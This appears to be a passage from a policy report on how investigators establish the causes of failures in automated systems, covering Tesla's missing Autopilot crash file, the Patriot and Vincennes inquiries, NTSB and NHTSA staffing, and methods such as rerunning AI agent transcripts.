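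Independent records reduce this risk. In San Antonio, the event data recorder that police read and the module that Ford decrypted both showed that nobody braked. Investigators had no such second source for the driver's glances or, in Philadelphia, for the confidence of the sensors. The board named Ford's design as a contributing factor in Philadelphia despite Ford's presence. That counts against the objection, but it does not rule out that Ford influenced some of the underlying facts.

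The system is also one-sided because NTSB rules exclude people who represent claimants. A bereaved family therefore normally has no expert present when a manufacturer decodes the data, and it may have to sue to get the records.

### The missing file in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. The crash killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla, and the dispute over the car's data lasted for years.

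The car had sent that data to Tesla almost at once. Electrek (2025), which is harshly critical of the company but cites the trial transcript, reported that within about three minutes the car had bundled sensor video, event data and other records into a single file, which it uploaded to Tesla's server before deleting its own copy. Tesla's system automatically confirmed receipt, according to court documents cited in a *Washington Post* story that The Spokesman-Review carried.

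Tesla nevertheless said that it could not find the data. Electrek reported that police investigators had also tried repeatedly to get it. In summer 2024, as a last attempt before trial, the plaintiffs' lawyers recovered the car's control units from the Florida Highway Patrol. According to passages from the *Post* quoted on the discussion site Tildes, Tesla proposed switching on the Autopilot unit to find out what it held, but a hacker known as greentheonly, who was advising the plaintiffs, strongly opposed this.

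He had reason to worry, because Tesla's cars at the time routinely marked their crash data for deletion after uploading it, as PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains. A marked file usually stays in place until the computer reuses the space, which may happen when somebody switches it on. The hacker worked instead from a forensic copy, a duplicate of everything in the unit's memory. Within minutes he found the marked data and confirmation that Tesla had received the file, according to the account quoted by FlowingData (2025). Tesla later admitted in court that it still had a copy.

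It is much harder to establish why Tesla had not produced the file. An accident reconstruction expert for the plaintiffs told jurors that the company had deleted data after the crash (Bolado, 2025, *Plaintiffs' Expert Says Tesla Deleted Data From Crashed Car*). According to a summary by the law firm Singleton Schreiber, a Tesla software manager testified that someone had probably deleted or moved the data by accident, but he did not know how or why. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling "clumsy". After the trial, Tesla said that it had made a mistake and had not acted deliberately, and argued that the evidence about missing data was irrelevant and had misled the jury (Fortune, 2025).

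The evidence is strong that Tesla received the file and that the plaintiffs could not get it for years, but it is weaker on intent. The jury's verdict does not settle the question of intent, because the jurors were deciding who was liable for the crash. In August 2025, they found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, and its share of the damages was about $243 million. The trial judge upheld the award in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). The case was still before an appeals court in July, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 (2026).

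The plaintiffs succeeded because a public agency had kept the hardware and because they found someone who understood it. Knowing how the cars work in general also helps. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who had no direct knowledge of the case, explained in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025) that a Tesla "phones home after the crash". An investigator who knows this can ask specifically for the uploaded file, and has reason to doubt the company if it says there isn't one.

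### A different remedy for each gap

Legal powers cannot recover data that no device recorded, such as the Ford's cruise-control setting. Data were also missing from the Toyota Prius that was pushed forward in Philadelphia, because its recorder worked only with the ignition on. The remedy is a recording rule that applies before the car is sold. The NTSB's proposed minimum covers engagement, alerts and faults, but not what the sensors detected or how confident the system was. If a car met only that minimum, investigators might still be unable to tell whether it had detected a stationary vehicle ahead.

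Sturdier storage and a second copy kept elsewhere would help prevent the loss of data that a device has recorded. If Ford's explanation was right, a backup power supply might have saved the San Antonio data, but the cause is unknown, so sending a copy off the car would be a safer remedy. Tesla's cars already sent a copy to the company, but they then deleted the original, so only the company had a copy that was easy to reach.

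When outsiders can't decode the data, investigators need a published format or a tool they can buy. The San Antonio car's infotainment unit might have shown whether the emergency-call feature was on, but investigators could read nothing from it because no commercially available hardware could extract the data at the time. In 2017, the NTSB asked for automation data to be readily available to its investigators and to NHTSA. The 2026 recommendation doesn't repeat that request, but it would add the data to the regulation on event data recorders, which already requires a commercially available tool. If that requirement covered the new data, police could read them as easily as they read the Fords' speed.

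In the Benavides case, the car recorded the crash and Tesla received the file, so better recorders would not have helped. When a company withholds or misplaces a record, the remedies are a duty to preserve and produce it, penalties for failing to do so, and a copy held by someone else. An outside copy is especially important for AI agents that run on a developer's servers, since an outside investigator may have no hardware to examine. Where there is hardware, investigators should take custody of it early and copy its memory before anyone switches it on.

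## How well have military inquiries explained automated failures?

When a weapon fails, the armed force that operates it usually owns the equipment, employs the witnesses and controls the records. Its investigators therefore depend less on a manufacturer than the NTSB did in the Ford cases. But the force is investigating itself and decides how much to publish. In the main cases since 1988, inquiries were good at establishing what the machines had done but had more trouble explaining why people acted on a wrong identification. The public often received only a summary.

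### Safety boards and legal investigations

The US Air Force runs separate safety and legal investigations. Its safety investigations have the same sole aim as those of civil boards, and the U.S. Air Force's *DAFMAN91-221* (2024) applies the same limit to safety investigations of weapons accidents. Legal investigations serve every other purpose, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Safety Investigations and Reports* (2021), and commanders may not use a safety report to decide whether to open a legal investigation.

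Witness statements to a safety board are privileged, meaning the service protects them and uses them only for prevention. The Mobility Forum's *What Every Aircraft Maintainer Needs to Know* (2025) explains that the investigating officer must tell witnesses that the Air Force does not use their statements as evidence for punishment or discipline. The NTSB makes no such promise. It can subpoena a witness, and the relevant parts of the testimony become public, according to the U.S. Air Force's *AFI91-206(I)* (2004).

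A legal investigation produces the report that the public may see. It can include an opinion on the cause, and it preserves evidence for lawsuits and disciplinary action. An older edition of the Air Force rules, excerpted by the standards catalogue GlobalSpec, requires legal and safety investigations to run separately so that privileged information does not leak into the public report. The public report may therefore lack the frankest testimony. The same edition gives safety investigations priority over legal ones except in cases of friendly fire, which include two of the best-known failures of an automated weapon.

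### Dhahran: a cause that arithmetic can check

On 25 February 1991, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A battery of Patriot air-defence missiles was protecting the nearby air base, but it never fired. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced the failure to the way the Patriot's computer handled time.

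After the radar detected a possible Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and ignored everything outside that area, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. The system's clock counted tenths of a second in whole numbers, which the computer converted into fractional numbers in registers of only 24 bits. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), this conversion lost a little precision, and the loss grew for as long as the system stayed on.

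Anyone can check the size of the error. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal. If the computer cuts it off after 23 binary places, the stored value is too small by 0.8 ÷ 2²³, or about 0.00000009537. In 100 hours the clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second, and 3,600,000 × 0.00000009537 is 0.3433 seconds. GAO gives the same number, and the calculation also reproduces the other errors in its table:

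| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Army officials told GAO that a Patriot could not track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50 per cent. Israeli data showed a shift of 20 per cent after eight hours, so tracking would fail after about 20 hours. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

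The distances are less consistent than the times. A shift of 687 metres in 0.3433 seconds implies a missile travelling at 2,000 metres per second, but GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 mph, which would produce a shift of about 575 metres. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because at any given speed the shift after 100 hours is five times the shift after 20.

More importantly, GAO does not explain why the clock errors failed to cancel. If the same error affected two successive readings, it would almost vanish when the computer subtracted one from the other to find the time between them. The arithmetic therefore confirms how far the clock was wrong, but not every step from the clock to the missed missile. For the other steps, GAO relied on the Army's own analyses, which it checked against the tracking programs and selected machine instructions.

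Investigators explained the Patriot failure without a recording from the battery involved. Patriots had no built-in data recorder, and US commanders did not use portable recorders because they feared the devices might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and their data revealed the problem. A recording from another battery is nearly as good for this kind of fault, because any Patriot with the same software develops the same error after the same number of hours.

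The battery was still running the old software at the time of the attack on 25 February because the correction didn't reach Dhahran until the next day. The Army had received the Israeli data on 11 February and released the correction on 16 February. On 21 February it warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but didn't give a number of hours, because officials assumed that nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the system, which took 60 to 90 seconds, would have set the clock back to zero.

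GAO began its review in June 1991 and published it on 4 February 1992, just over 11 months after the attack. It did not send the Department of Defense a draft for comment but discussed the facts with the officials involved.

### USS Vincennes: the tapes against the crew

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, which was carrying some 290 people over the Persian Gulf. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter. Rear Admiral William Fogarty received orders that day to investigate and signed his report 25 days later. The defense secretary approved it on 19 August.

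Fogarty could work quickly because the ship's Aegis combat system, which links its radar, displays and weapons, had recorded its own data. A Navy laboratory in Virginia signed for the tapes on 6 July and sent preliminary results two days later. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) shows how far the tapes differed from what the ship had reported on the day:

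| | Ship's report after the engagement | Recorded data at firing |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,800 feet and descending | 12,950 feet and climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | 385 knots |
| Identification signal | Included a military code linked to Iranian F-14s | Only a code of the type that airliners use |

The identification signal comes from identification friend or foe (IFF), a system in which a ship or battery sends a radio query and the aircraft's transponder answers with a code. The investigators found a plausible source for the military code. An operator had selected the aircraft as it left Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civilian and military flights. For almost 90 seconds, his equipment kept querying the area around the airport as the airliner flew away. Atmospheric conditions were carrying signals unusually far, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered. The report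 also traced one supervisor's memory of the airliner being at 7,800 feet to a reading taken 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the airliner was falling.

The investigators could not determine why a sailor, the tactical information coordinator, had reported that the aircraft was descending before the captain fired, when his display would have shown its altitude rising. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously fits new information to what he already expects. Fogarty also thought the sailor might have called out the falling distance and been misheard as giving the altitude, or might have confused the two numbers on his screen. Three other crew members supported the sailor's account, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, observed that they might not have reached it independently.

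Senior officers also disagreed about whether the false report had mattered. General George Crist, whose command had ordered the investigation, wrote that it might have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, given how little time the captain had. Better data might have narrowed this dispute, but nobody could extract the display system's records, so investigators could not determine what the captain and two of his senior officers had done at their consoles.

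Fogarty found that Aegis had worked as designed, and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. But Fogarty also recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the ship's large screens, which displayed an aircraft's position but not its height, and making the identification equipment follow a selected aircraft automatically. If those changes would have made the mistake less likely, the existing design meets the Annex 13 definition of a contributing factor, even though nothing had broken.

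Several people who judged the case had an interest in it. Fogarty served on Crist's staff, and a subordinate commander of Crist's had agreed to the engagement. Crowe had already told the public that the aircraft was diving, flying faster than 500 mph and outside its normal corridor. The report contradicted all three claims, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. In his review, Crowe called Iran's actions "the proximate cause" and recommended cancelling a letter of censure that Crist had issued to the captain's air-defence adviser. The defense secretary withdrew the letter and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, announced psychological testing for operators and changes to the displays.

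The command's interest thus influenced the judgement of responsibility more than the account of events, because the tapes limited what anyone could plausibly claim had happened. The published version omits names, most of the rules of engagement and parts of the timeline. Fogarty lacked the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage, which he had requested from Iran through diplomatic channels.

### The Patriot in 2003

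During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft on their own side. On 22 March 2003, a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado and killed its crew of two. The Patriot's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, and had received no answer to its identification query. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in what they believed was self-defence.

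A Royal Air Force board of inquiry worked in parallel with US Army investigators, who shared their information. It had the Tornado's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from witnesses of both nationalities. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) lists contributory factors on both sides:

- The Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered many types used around the world. The board thought they should have been much narrower and based on the known Iraqi threat.
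- The crew's training taught them to react quickly and trust the system, and gave little attention to false alarms. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a limited picture of the airspace.
- The battery had not loaded one set of identification codes, which all coalition aircraft were using.
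- The Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew did not know about.

The board established the transponder fault partly by elimination. It found no firm evidence that the Tornado had responded to any query during its flight, and it ruled out external damage and a mistake by the navigator. It considered a power failure the most likely explanation, because some power failures gave no warning in the cockpit. It asked for further research.

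US Central Command announced its own conclusion on 14 May 2004, the day the British summary appeared. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that officials attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed existing rules. The British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament the same day that no single cause was to blame, and named the wide criteria and weak rules of engagement alongside the transponder. The two accounts are compatible on the facts, but the American announcement gave most prominence to the fault in the British aircraft, while the British one also identified weaknesses in American software and rules. Readers of one account would therefore have a different idea of what needed fixing from readers of the other.

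On 2 April 2003, two Patriot batteries misidentified a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet as an Iraqi missile, and US missiles shot it down, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Central Command released a summary of its investigation in December 2004. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004) attributes the delay of more than 20 months to a request by Central Command's commander for a review of the findings. The summary established that soldiers had violated launch procedures but, as the news story *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* pointed out, did not explain the misidentification.

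The Defense Science Board, which advises the defense secretary, examined the friendly-fire incidents as a group instead of focusing on a single aircraft. Its task force worked from August 2003 to June 2004 and heard from the Army, the Air Force, Central Command and the Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon. In its public summary, the Defense Science Board (2005) concluded that the data were often too limited to determine the incidents' exact causes. It still identified three general weaknesses: unreliable identification equipment, poor sharing of information between air-defence systems, and a largely automatic way of operating the Patriot that did not suit the conditions.

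Trusting every alarm was risky because coalition flights far outnumbered enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles. If the software had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real attacks, and a crew trained to trust every alarm would have been wrong nearly a third of the time. The task force recommended more control by operators. It also wrote that many training exercises had already exposed the poor performance of the identification equipment, and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed it. The Tornado's fault was therefore one instance of a known weakness, which the British summary does not mention.

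### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and its grounds. Reports say between 150 and 175 people died, most of them children. According to Newsweek, the Pentagon had published no findings, including on the cause, by 26 November, nearly nine months later.

The inquiry seems to have moved faster than the release of its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, relaying a CNN report from July, said that the inquiry began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike. KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described it as in its final stages on 19 June. Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers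 demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026).

The public knows about the cause only from officials speaking to journalists. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the unreleased review had cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI as contributing factors. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, relayed this account. Its headline goes well beyond what the officials said, because they listed AI as one factor among several and the Pentagon has not publicly adopted their account.

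The AI system in question is Maven, Palantir's targeting software, which reportedly included Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

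These statements contradict one another less than they might seem to. Overreliance is a failure by a system's users, and it can happen even when the software works as designed. For example, a program might correctly retrieve an outdated record that nobody checks against a recent photograph. Amodei's answer also suggests that an AI developer whose model runs inside a military system may not know whether the model was used in a decision, whereas Ford could decode its cars' data for the NTSB. In that case, only investigators with access to the military's records could find out.

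### What limited these inquiries most

| Event | Time until the findings came out | What the public received |
|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, July 1988 | 1.5 months | Report with deletions |
| Dhahran, February 1991 | 11 months | GAO report with calculations |
| Tornado, March 2003 | 14 months | Non-technical summary |
| Hornet, April 2003 | 20 months | Summary without a reason for the misidentification |
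| Minab, February 2026 | Unreleased after 9 months | Nothing official |

Speed was the least important limit on these inquiries. Most published sooner than the civil transport investigations whose median was about 20 months, and the fastest gave one of the most detailed accounts. More time would not have recovered the display records missing from the Vincennes. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025) describes a more recent case, in which the cruiser fired on two friendly jets on 22 December 2024 and destroyed one. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the Navy released its findings on 4 December 2025, less than a year later.

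Classification harmed public understanding more than it harmed the investigations. The full Defense Science Board report is classified, so outsiders can't check how it reached its conclusions or which data were missing. But the task force had access to secret material and still found the data insufficient, so secrecy was not the reason it couldn't determine the exact causes. Commanders' interests had a similar effect. A commander's review held back the Hornet findings, and Crowe's review removed the only censure in the Vincennes case, but no good evidence shows that command pressure changed the technical findings in either case.

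Causes were hardest to find when human and machine decisions were mixed. At Dhahran, an error in the code made the computer lose the target, and no operator made a mistake at that moment. On the Vincennes, the computer had the right altitude, but people acted on a wrong one. Investigators could recover the computer's data but had no comparable record of what each person had seen, heard and believed. The Tornado's crew died because a machine misclassified their aircraft and soldiers accepted the classification, as they had been trained to do. There is no way to calculate how much of the responsibility belongs to the machine and how much to the soldiers.

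The Minab inquiry faces the same problem, and none of its evidence is public. To support a finding of overreliance on AI, the Pentagon would need to establish what the software showed the people who approved the target, what other information they had, and how long they spent checking it. If it releases only a summary without those facts, the role of AI in the strike will remain unclear, as does the reason two Patriot batteries mistook a Navy jet for a missile.

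## Do investigators have the people and skills?

Even when investigators obtain every record of a failure, they need time and people who can interpret the records. The two US federal agencies that investigate crashes involving driving automation have both shrunk since 2024, the NTSB by about 7 per cent and NHTSA by about 30 per cent. Neither agency's budget tables show how many staff can analyse software. Hiring alone may not be enough. NHTSA's defects office grew by more than half between 2016 and 2021 but opened no more investigations than before.

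### The NTSB's staff and workload

The NTSB had 445 employees at its peak in fiscal 2024, which ended in September 2024. It had 412 on 1 June 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2026 Budget Request* (2025), and 416 on 30 September 2025, according to its *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). The agency attributes the decline to retirements, other departures and a federal hiring freeze, from which it won some exemptions. It expected to lose more people in fiscal 2026.

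These employees respond to more than 1,300 new domestic accidents and incidents a year and about 450 abroad, but many of the employees are not investigators. In fiscal 2025 the agency used 421 full-time equivalents (one equals a person working full time for a year). Only 263 of these were in the offices that investigate each mode of transport or in the engineering office that supports them.

The NTSB has asked for $187 million for fiscal 2027, but $42 million of that is a one-off sum for moving its headquarters. The remaining $145 million is the same as in the two previous years, so inflation will reduce its value. The agency plans to cover higher rent by spending less on contractors, computer systems and investigative equipment. About 74 per cent of its budget goes on employees, and it warns that without the relocation money it would have to cut safety staff significantly.

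The highway office, which handled the Uber and Ford crashes, had the equivalent of 33 full-time staff in fiscal 2025, including report writers. It issued eight investigation reports that year. The reports took 19 to 25 months, with a median of about 22, even though none of the crash summaries mentions driving automation and most of the causes were familiar ones, such as fatigue, texting and an underinflated tire.

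The office also had at least 18 significant investigations open at the end of the year. At eight reports a year, it would need more than two years to finish them, even if no new crashes occurred. This makes it more likely that the Ford investigations took 25 months mainly because they were in a queue. Hiring a specialist in driving software would do little to shorten that queue if the same few people still had to write and review every report.

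### Who reads the software?

A standard NTSB highway team has an investigator in charge and five others, who specialise in vehicles, highways, human performance, survival and the companies that run trucks and buses. Two experts in crash reconstruction support all the teams. Software is not a listed specialism, though the vehicle specialist or someone in the Office of Research and Engineering may handle it.

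That office serves every mode of transport and had the equivalent of 45 full-time staff in fiscal 2025. One of its four divisions reads data from recorders, phones and other devices. It processed 529 devices that year, or about two every working day. The NTSB's main personnel table counts staff only by office, so it has no separate figure for the recorder division, and it has no category for automation or software. The agency's chief data scientist is also its chief AI officer, but that job is to apply AI to the agency's own work, not to investigate AI systems that have failed.

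Only one member of the group that examined Uber's software in the Tempe investigation came from the NTSB, which suggests how few people with this expertise an agency may have. One capable investigator can achieve a lot when the company cooperates. But if that person leaves, or two such crashes happen in the same month, the agency may have nobody else to do the work.

### More staff, but no more investigations

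NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation examines complaints about vehicles and can press manufacturers to recall them. An audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General, *NHTSA Has Not Fully Established and Applied Its Risk-Based Process* (2023), found that the defects office missed its own deadlines in 26 of 27 investigations sampled from 2018 and 2019, and in seven of eight sampled from 2021.

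| Type of case | Target (days) | Average days open, 2018–2019 sample | Average days open, 2021 sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation, the first formal stage | 120 | 617 | 296 |
| Engineering analysis, the more detailed second stage | 365 | 1,001 | 307 (one case) |
| Petition from the public | 120 | 339 | 175 (one case) |

The later figures look better partly because the cases were newer. Half of the 2021 sample was still open when the auditors did their analysis, so its averages would keep rising. Eleven cases in the earlier sample were also still open. The office had not revised its targets since 2011, and some may be unrealistic for complicated vehicles. But the gap between the 120-day target and the 617-day average is too large to blame on an ambitious target.

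Staff told the auditors that they had limited resources and an unprecedented volume of correspondence. They also described delays that had little to do with technical difficulty, such as managers taking time to approve decisions and to reject petitions tactfully, and manufacturers asking for extensions. In April 2021, for example, one manufacturer asked for more time to supply information due in June. The office's leaders agreed that month but didn't tell the investigator, so the memorandum recording the extension wasn't ready until October.

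The office's five investigative divisions and two supporting divisions grew by 63 per cent, from 54 full-time employees in 2016 to 88 in 2021. But the office opened an average of 17 preliminary evaluations and four engineering analyses a year from 2018 to 2021, compared with 18 and five a year from 2015 to 2017.

This comparison somewhat understates the office's work, because much of it never becomes a formal investigation. In 2019 NHTSA received 75,267 complaints and oversaw 966 recalls, while the office opened 88 investigations of all kinds. Manufacturers often began a recall after talking with the office's staff and before the office opened a case. The additional employees may have produced more of these early recalls, which would help drivers more than a larger number of slow investigations.

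The auditors' other findings are harder to excuse. The office kept its information in several systems that didn't connect, partly because of problems with contractors and staffing. Documents were missing from 22 of the 24 files the auditors could check in the earlier sample. And 41 per cent of the office's records of possible defects, including some about fires and fuel leaks, had no priority score. Without those scores, managers had no consistent way to assign new staff to the most dangerous problems first.

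*DOT Audit Criticizes Federal Safety Investigations* (Automotive Fleet, 2015) describes an earlier complaint about skills. An audit that followed General Motors' recalls of faulty ignition switches criticised the data analysis, size and training of NHTSA's defects office. Even better analysts would have depended on what manufacturers chose to tell them. Toyota forfeited $1.2 billion for intentionally concealing information about defects from NHTSA, according to testimony by the DOT Office of Inspector General, whose investigators worked on the criminal case.

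### The cuts of 2025

NHTSA grew by 30 per cent under President Biden, to about 800 employees, then dismissed 4 per cent of them early in 2025, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Highway safety agency cuts 4% of its staff*. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Shedding More Than 25% of Employees* (2025) reported that by July the agency was losing more than a quarter of its workforce. Mondaq's *Driving Into 2026* attributes the reduction to buyouts, retirements and the dismissal of probationary employees. NHTSA reportedly had 554 active employees in January 2026, down from a peak of 790 in 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026).

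NHTSA's staffing shows little sign of recovery. Its *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 2027* gives 782 full-time equivalents for fiscal 2025, 590 for 2026 and 544 for 2027. (The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Transportation FY2027 Funding Request* (2026) gives 762 for 2025, which makes the first fall 23 per cent instead of 25.) The further drop planned for 2027 should not reduce the number of investigators, because it comes from moving 59 support posts to the department's central office. The plan also adds 13 full-time equivalents, a small gain after the loss of nearly 200, to reflect a full year's work by staff who joined during 2026.

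What happened to the defects office itself is less clear. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in July 2025 that the department had cut no safety-critical employees. The advocacy page *Don't Throw Auto Safety in Reverse* claims that several members of the defects office lost their jobs and that the remaining staff could not open their former colleagues' files. Both statements could be true if the department did not count those jobs as safety-critical. NHTSA's personnel tables don't show whether the office lost staff, because they group employees by funding source rather than by office. They do show that money for enforcement programmes fell from $19.3 million to $15.7 million between fiscal 2025 and 2026.

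The agency has kept opening cases. It had 73 defect investigations open in July 2025, eight of them involving Tesla, according to Insurance Journal (2025), and Mondaq counted more than 30 that it had opened or upgraded since that January. But opening a case takes much less work than finishing one, so the time these cases stay open will be a better measure of how the cuts have affected the agency. The simplest way to measure that would be to repeat the 2023 audit.

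### The skills an AI investigation needs

An investigation of an AI agent would need some skills that transport agencies already have and others that they mostly lack.

Investigators are most familiar with securing evidence. The NTSB's recorder laboratory already recovers data from damaged devices, and the practice of making a forensic copy before examining a device applies equally to servers. An investigator of AI agents would also need to know which records to request, which a digital forensics specialist could probably learn fairly quickly.

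Reading transcripts is less technical but takes a lot of time. If each transcript takes 20 minutes, one person would need about 50 hours to read the 149 reruns that a one-in-fifty fault requires, and another 50 hours for each changed condition the team wants to compare. Software, including other AI models, can search for the interesting passages, but someone still has to check that it has not missed or misread the important ones. Readers of long transcripts also need to understand the job the agent was doing. Someone who doesn't know how a retailer organises its databases may not notice that the agent has chosen the wrong one.

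The largest gap in investigators' skills is probably in designing experiments. Crash investigators already run some, and the NTSB's phone test in Dearborn was a good one. Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash was less informative, because the company had changed several things in the software at once. An investigator trained in experimental methods would have asked Uber to run the original software with only the rule about discarded positions changed. Such requests would be central to almost every investigation of an AI agent, and the investigator would need to know enough statistics to tell a real effect from chance.

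Knowledge of how a particular model was trained is the hardest kind to find outside the company that made it. An outsider can learn how developers train models in general, but perhaps only a few of the company's employees know about the decision that might explain a particular failure, such as what to reward in training. General expertise would still help an outsider ask for the right documents and recognise an incomplete answer.

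One person is unlikely to be good at all four. The NTSB's highway teams, which have one investigator in charge and several specialists, are a sensible model, though the specialisms would be different.

### Where the people could come from

Permanent employees are the most independent option but the slowest to assemble. NHTSA's defects office added 34 people in five years, or about seven a year, during a period of growth. The NTSB added four in total between June and September 2025, under a hiring freeze. The cost is moderate. The NTSB's 2027 request includes $107 million in pay and benefits for 445 full-time equivalents, or about $241,000 each. Ten software investigators at that average would cost $2.4 million a year, less than 2 per cent of the agency's $145 million for operations. People who have trained AI models might well cost more, and they would need laboratory equipment and computing.

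Specialists borrowed from another public body can start sooner and have no stake in the manufacturer's success. NHTSA's defects office sends some tests to the agency's own vehicle research centre, and the NTSB's engineering office lends its experts to investigations in every mode of transport. Sharing works well when each team needs a rare skill only occasionally, but less well after a major accident, when several teams may want the same person, or when the specialist's usual employer calls them back.

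Contractors can supply a skill for a few months without a permanent salary. However, the law that funds the NTSB caps pay for individual experts and consultants at the daily equivalent of GS-15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale. An agency that can't match the market rate may have to hire a firm instead, and a firm that knows AI well enough may also work for AI developers. Contractors also need supervision from permanent staff who can judge an analysis of a model. Without such staff, the agency has to take the contractor's conclusion on trust.

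People seconded from industry have the most current knowledge, and their employers may pay for them. The party system already works much like this. The weakness is that the manufacturer's own staff have a conflict of interest. Staff from a rival company would have less reason to protect the manufacturer, but they might want to damage it, and the manufacturer might refuse to show them its code. It is therefore safer to use secondees for work that someone else can repeat, such as extracting data or running an agreed experiment, than to have them decide which explanations to test.

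For that reason, the first few permanent posts are probably more useful than a larger number of temporary ones. A few employees who can spot a discrepancy in an AI agent's records and ask for the right test, as the NTSB's investigators did in the Ford cases, would make every contractor and secondee more effective. The defects office's experience suggests they would also need a working file system and managers who approve decisions promptly, or their cases would be delayed too.

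## How can anyone tell that the right cause was found?

Even a well-staffed team can settle on the wrong cause. Investigators can check a causal finding by asking whether it explains the whole sequence of events, whether the evidence rules out other explanations, whether changing the supposed cause changes the outcome, and whether the remedy stops the failure from recurring. The last check matters most to the public, but it can take a year or more. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, worked out in October 2025 why its cars were driving past stopped school buses, and finished installing a correction on 17 November. A year later, NHTSA announced that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the correction was installed.

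### Checking the explanation

A causal account should fit every recorded event, including the timing and any details that seem odd. GAO's explanation of the Patriot failure at Dhahran does well by this standard because it predicts the size of the clock error after any number of hours, although it leaves one step unexplained. A gap like that calls for more investigation, but a complete account can be more misleading, because several accounts can often fit the same few facts. In the Katy crash, for example, either a medical emergency or a mistaken pedal would explain a fully pressed accelerator.

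Investigators rule out rival explanations by listing the possible ones and looking for evidence that only one of them predicts. This works badly if the true explanation isn't on the list. The British board that examined the Tornado's transponder reached its explanation partly by elimination, so its request for further research was sensible. New evidence can also overturn a first answer, as it did when Anthropic revised its diagnosis of one of its own incidents.

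Investigators can check more directly by changing the supposed cause and seeing whether the failure still happens. They can do this in a simulation, on a test track or, with an AI agent, by resampling. Resampling means restarting the model from a point in its transcript, often after an edit. The result is hard to interpret if several things change at once, as they did in Uber's simulation of the Tempe crash.

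Even a clean experiment may not single out one cause. In Tempe, either an attentive operator or Volvo's own brakes would probably have prevented the death, so the operator's inattention and the disabled brakes both count as causes. An experiment can also miss a real cause. Suppose the retailer's database had both "old" and "test" in its name. Removing only one of those words might not have changed the agent's choice, because the other would still have misled it.

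### Waymo and the school buses

NHTSA opened its first investigation of Waymo and school buses on 17 October 2025, after a media report about a car that drove around a stopped bus near children getting off. Waymo was already looking into a rise in such events. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September.

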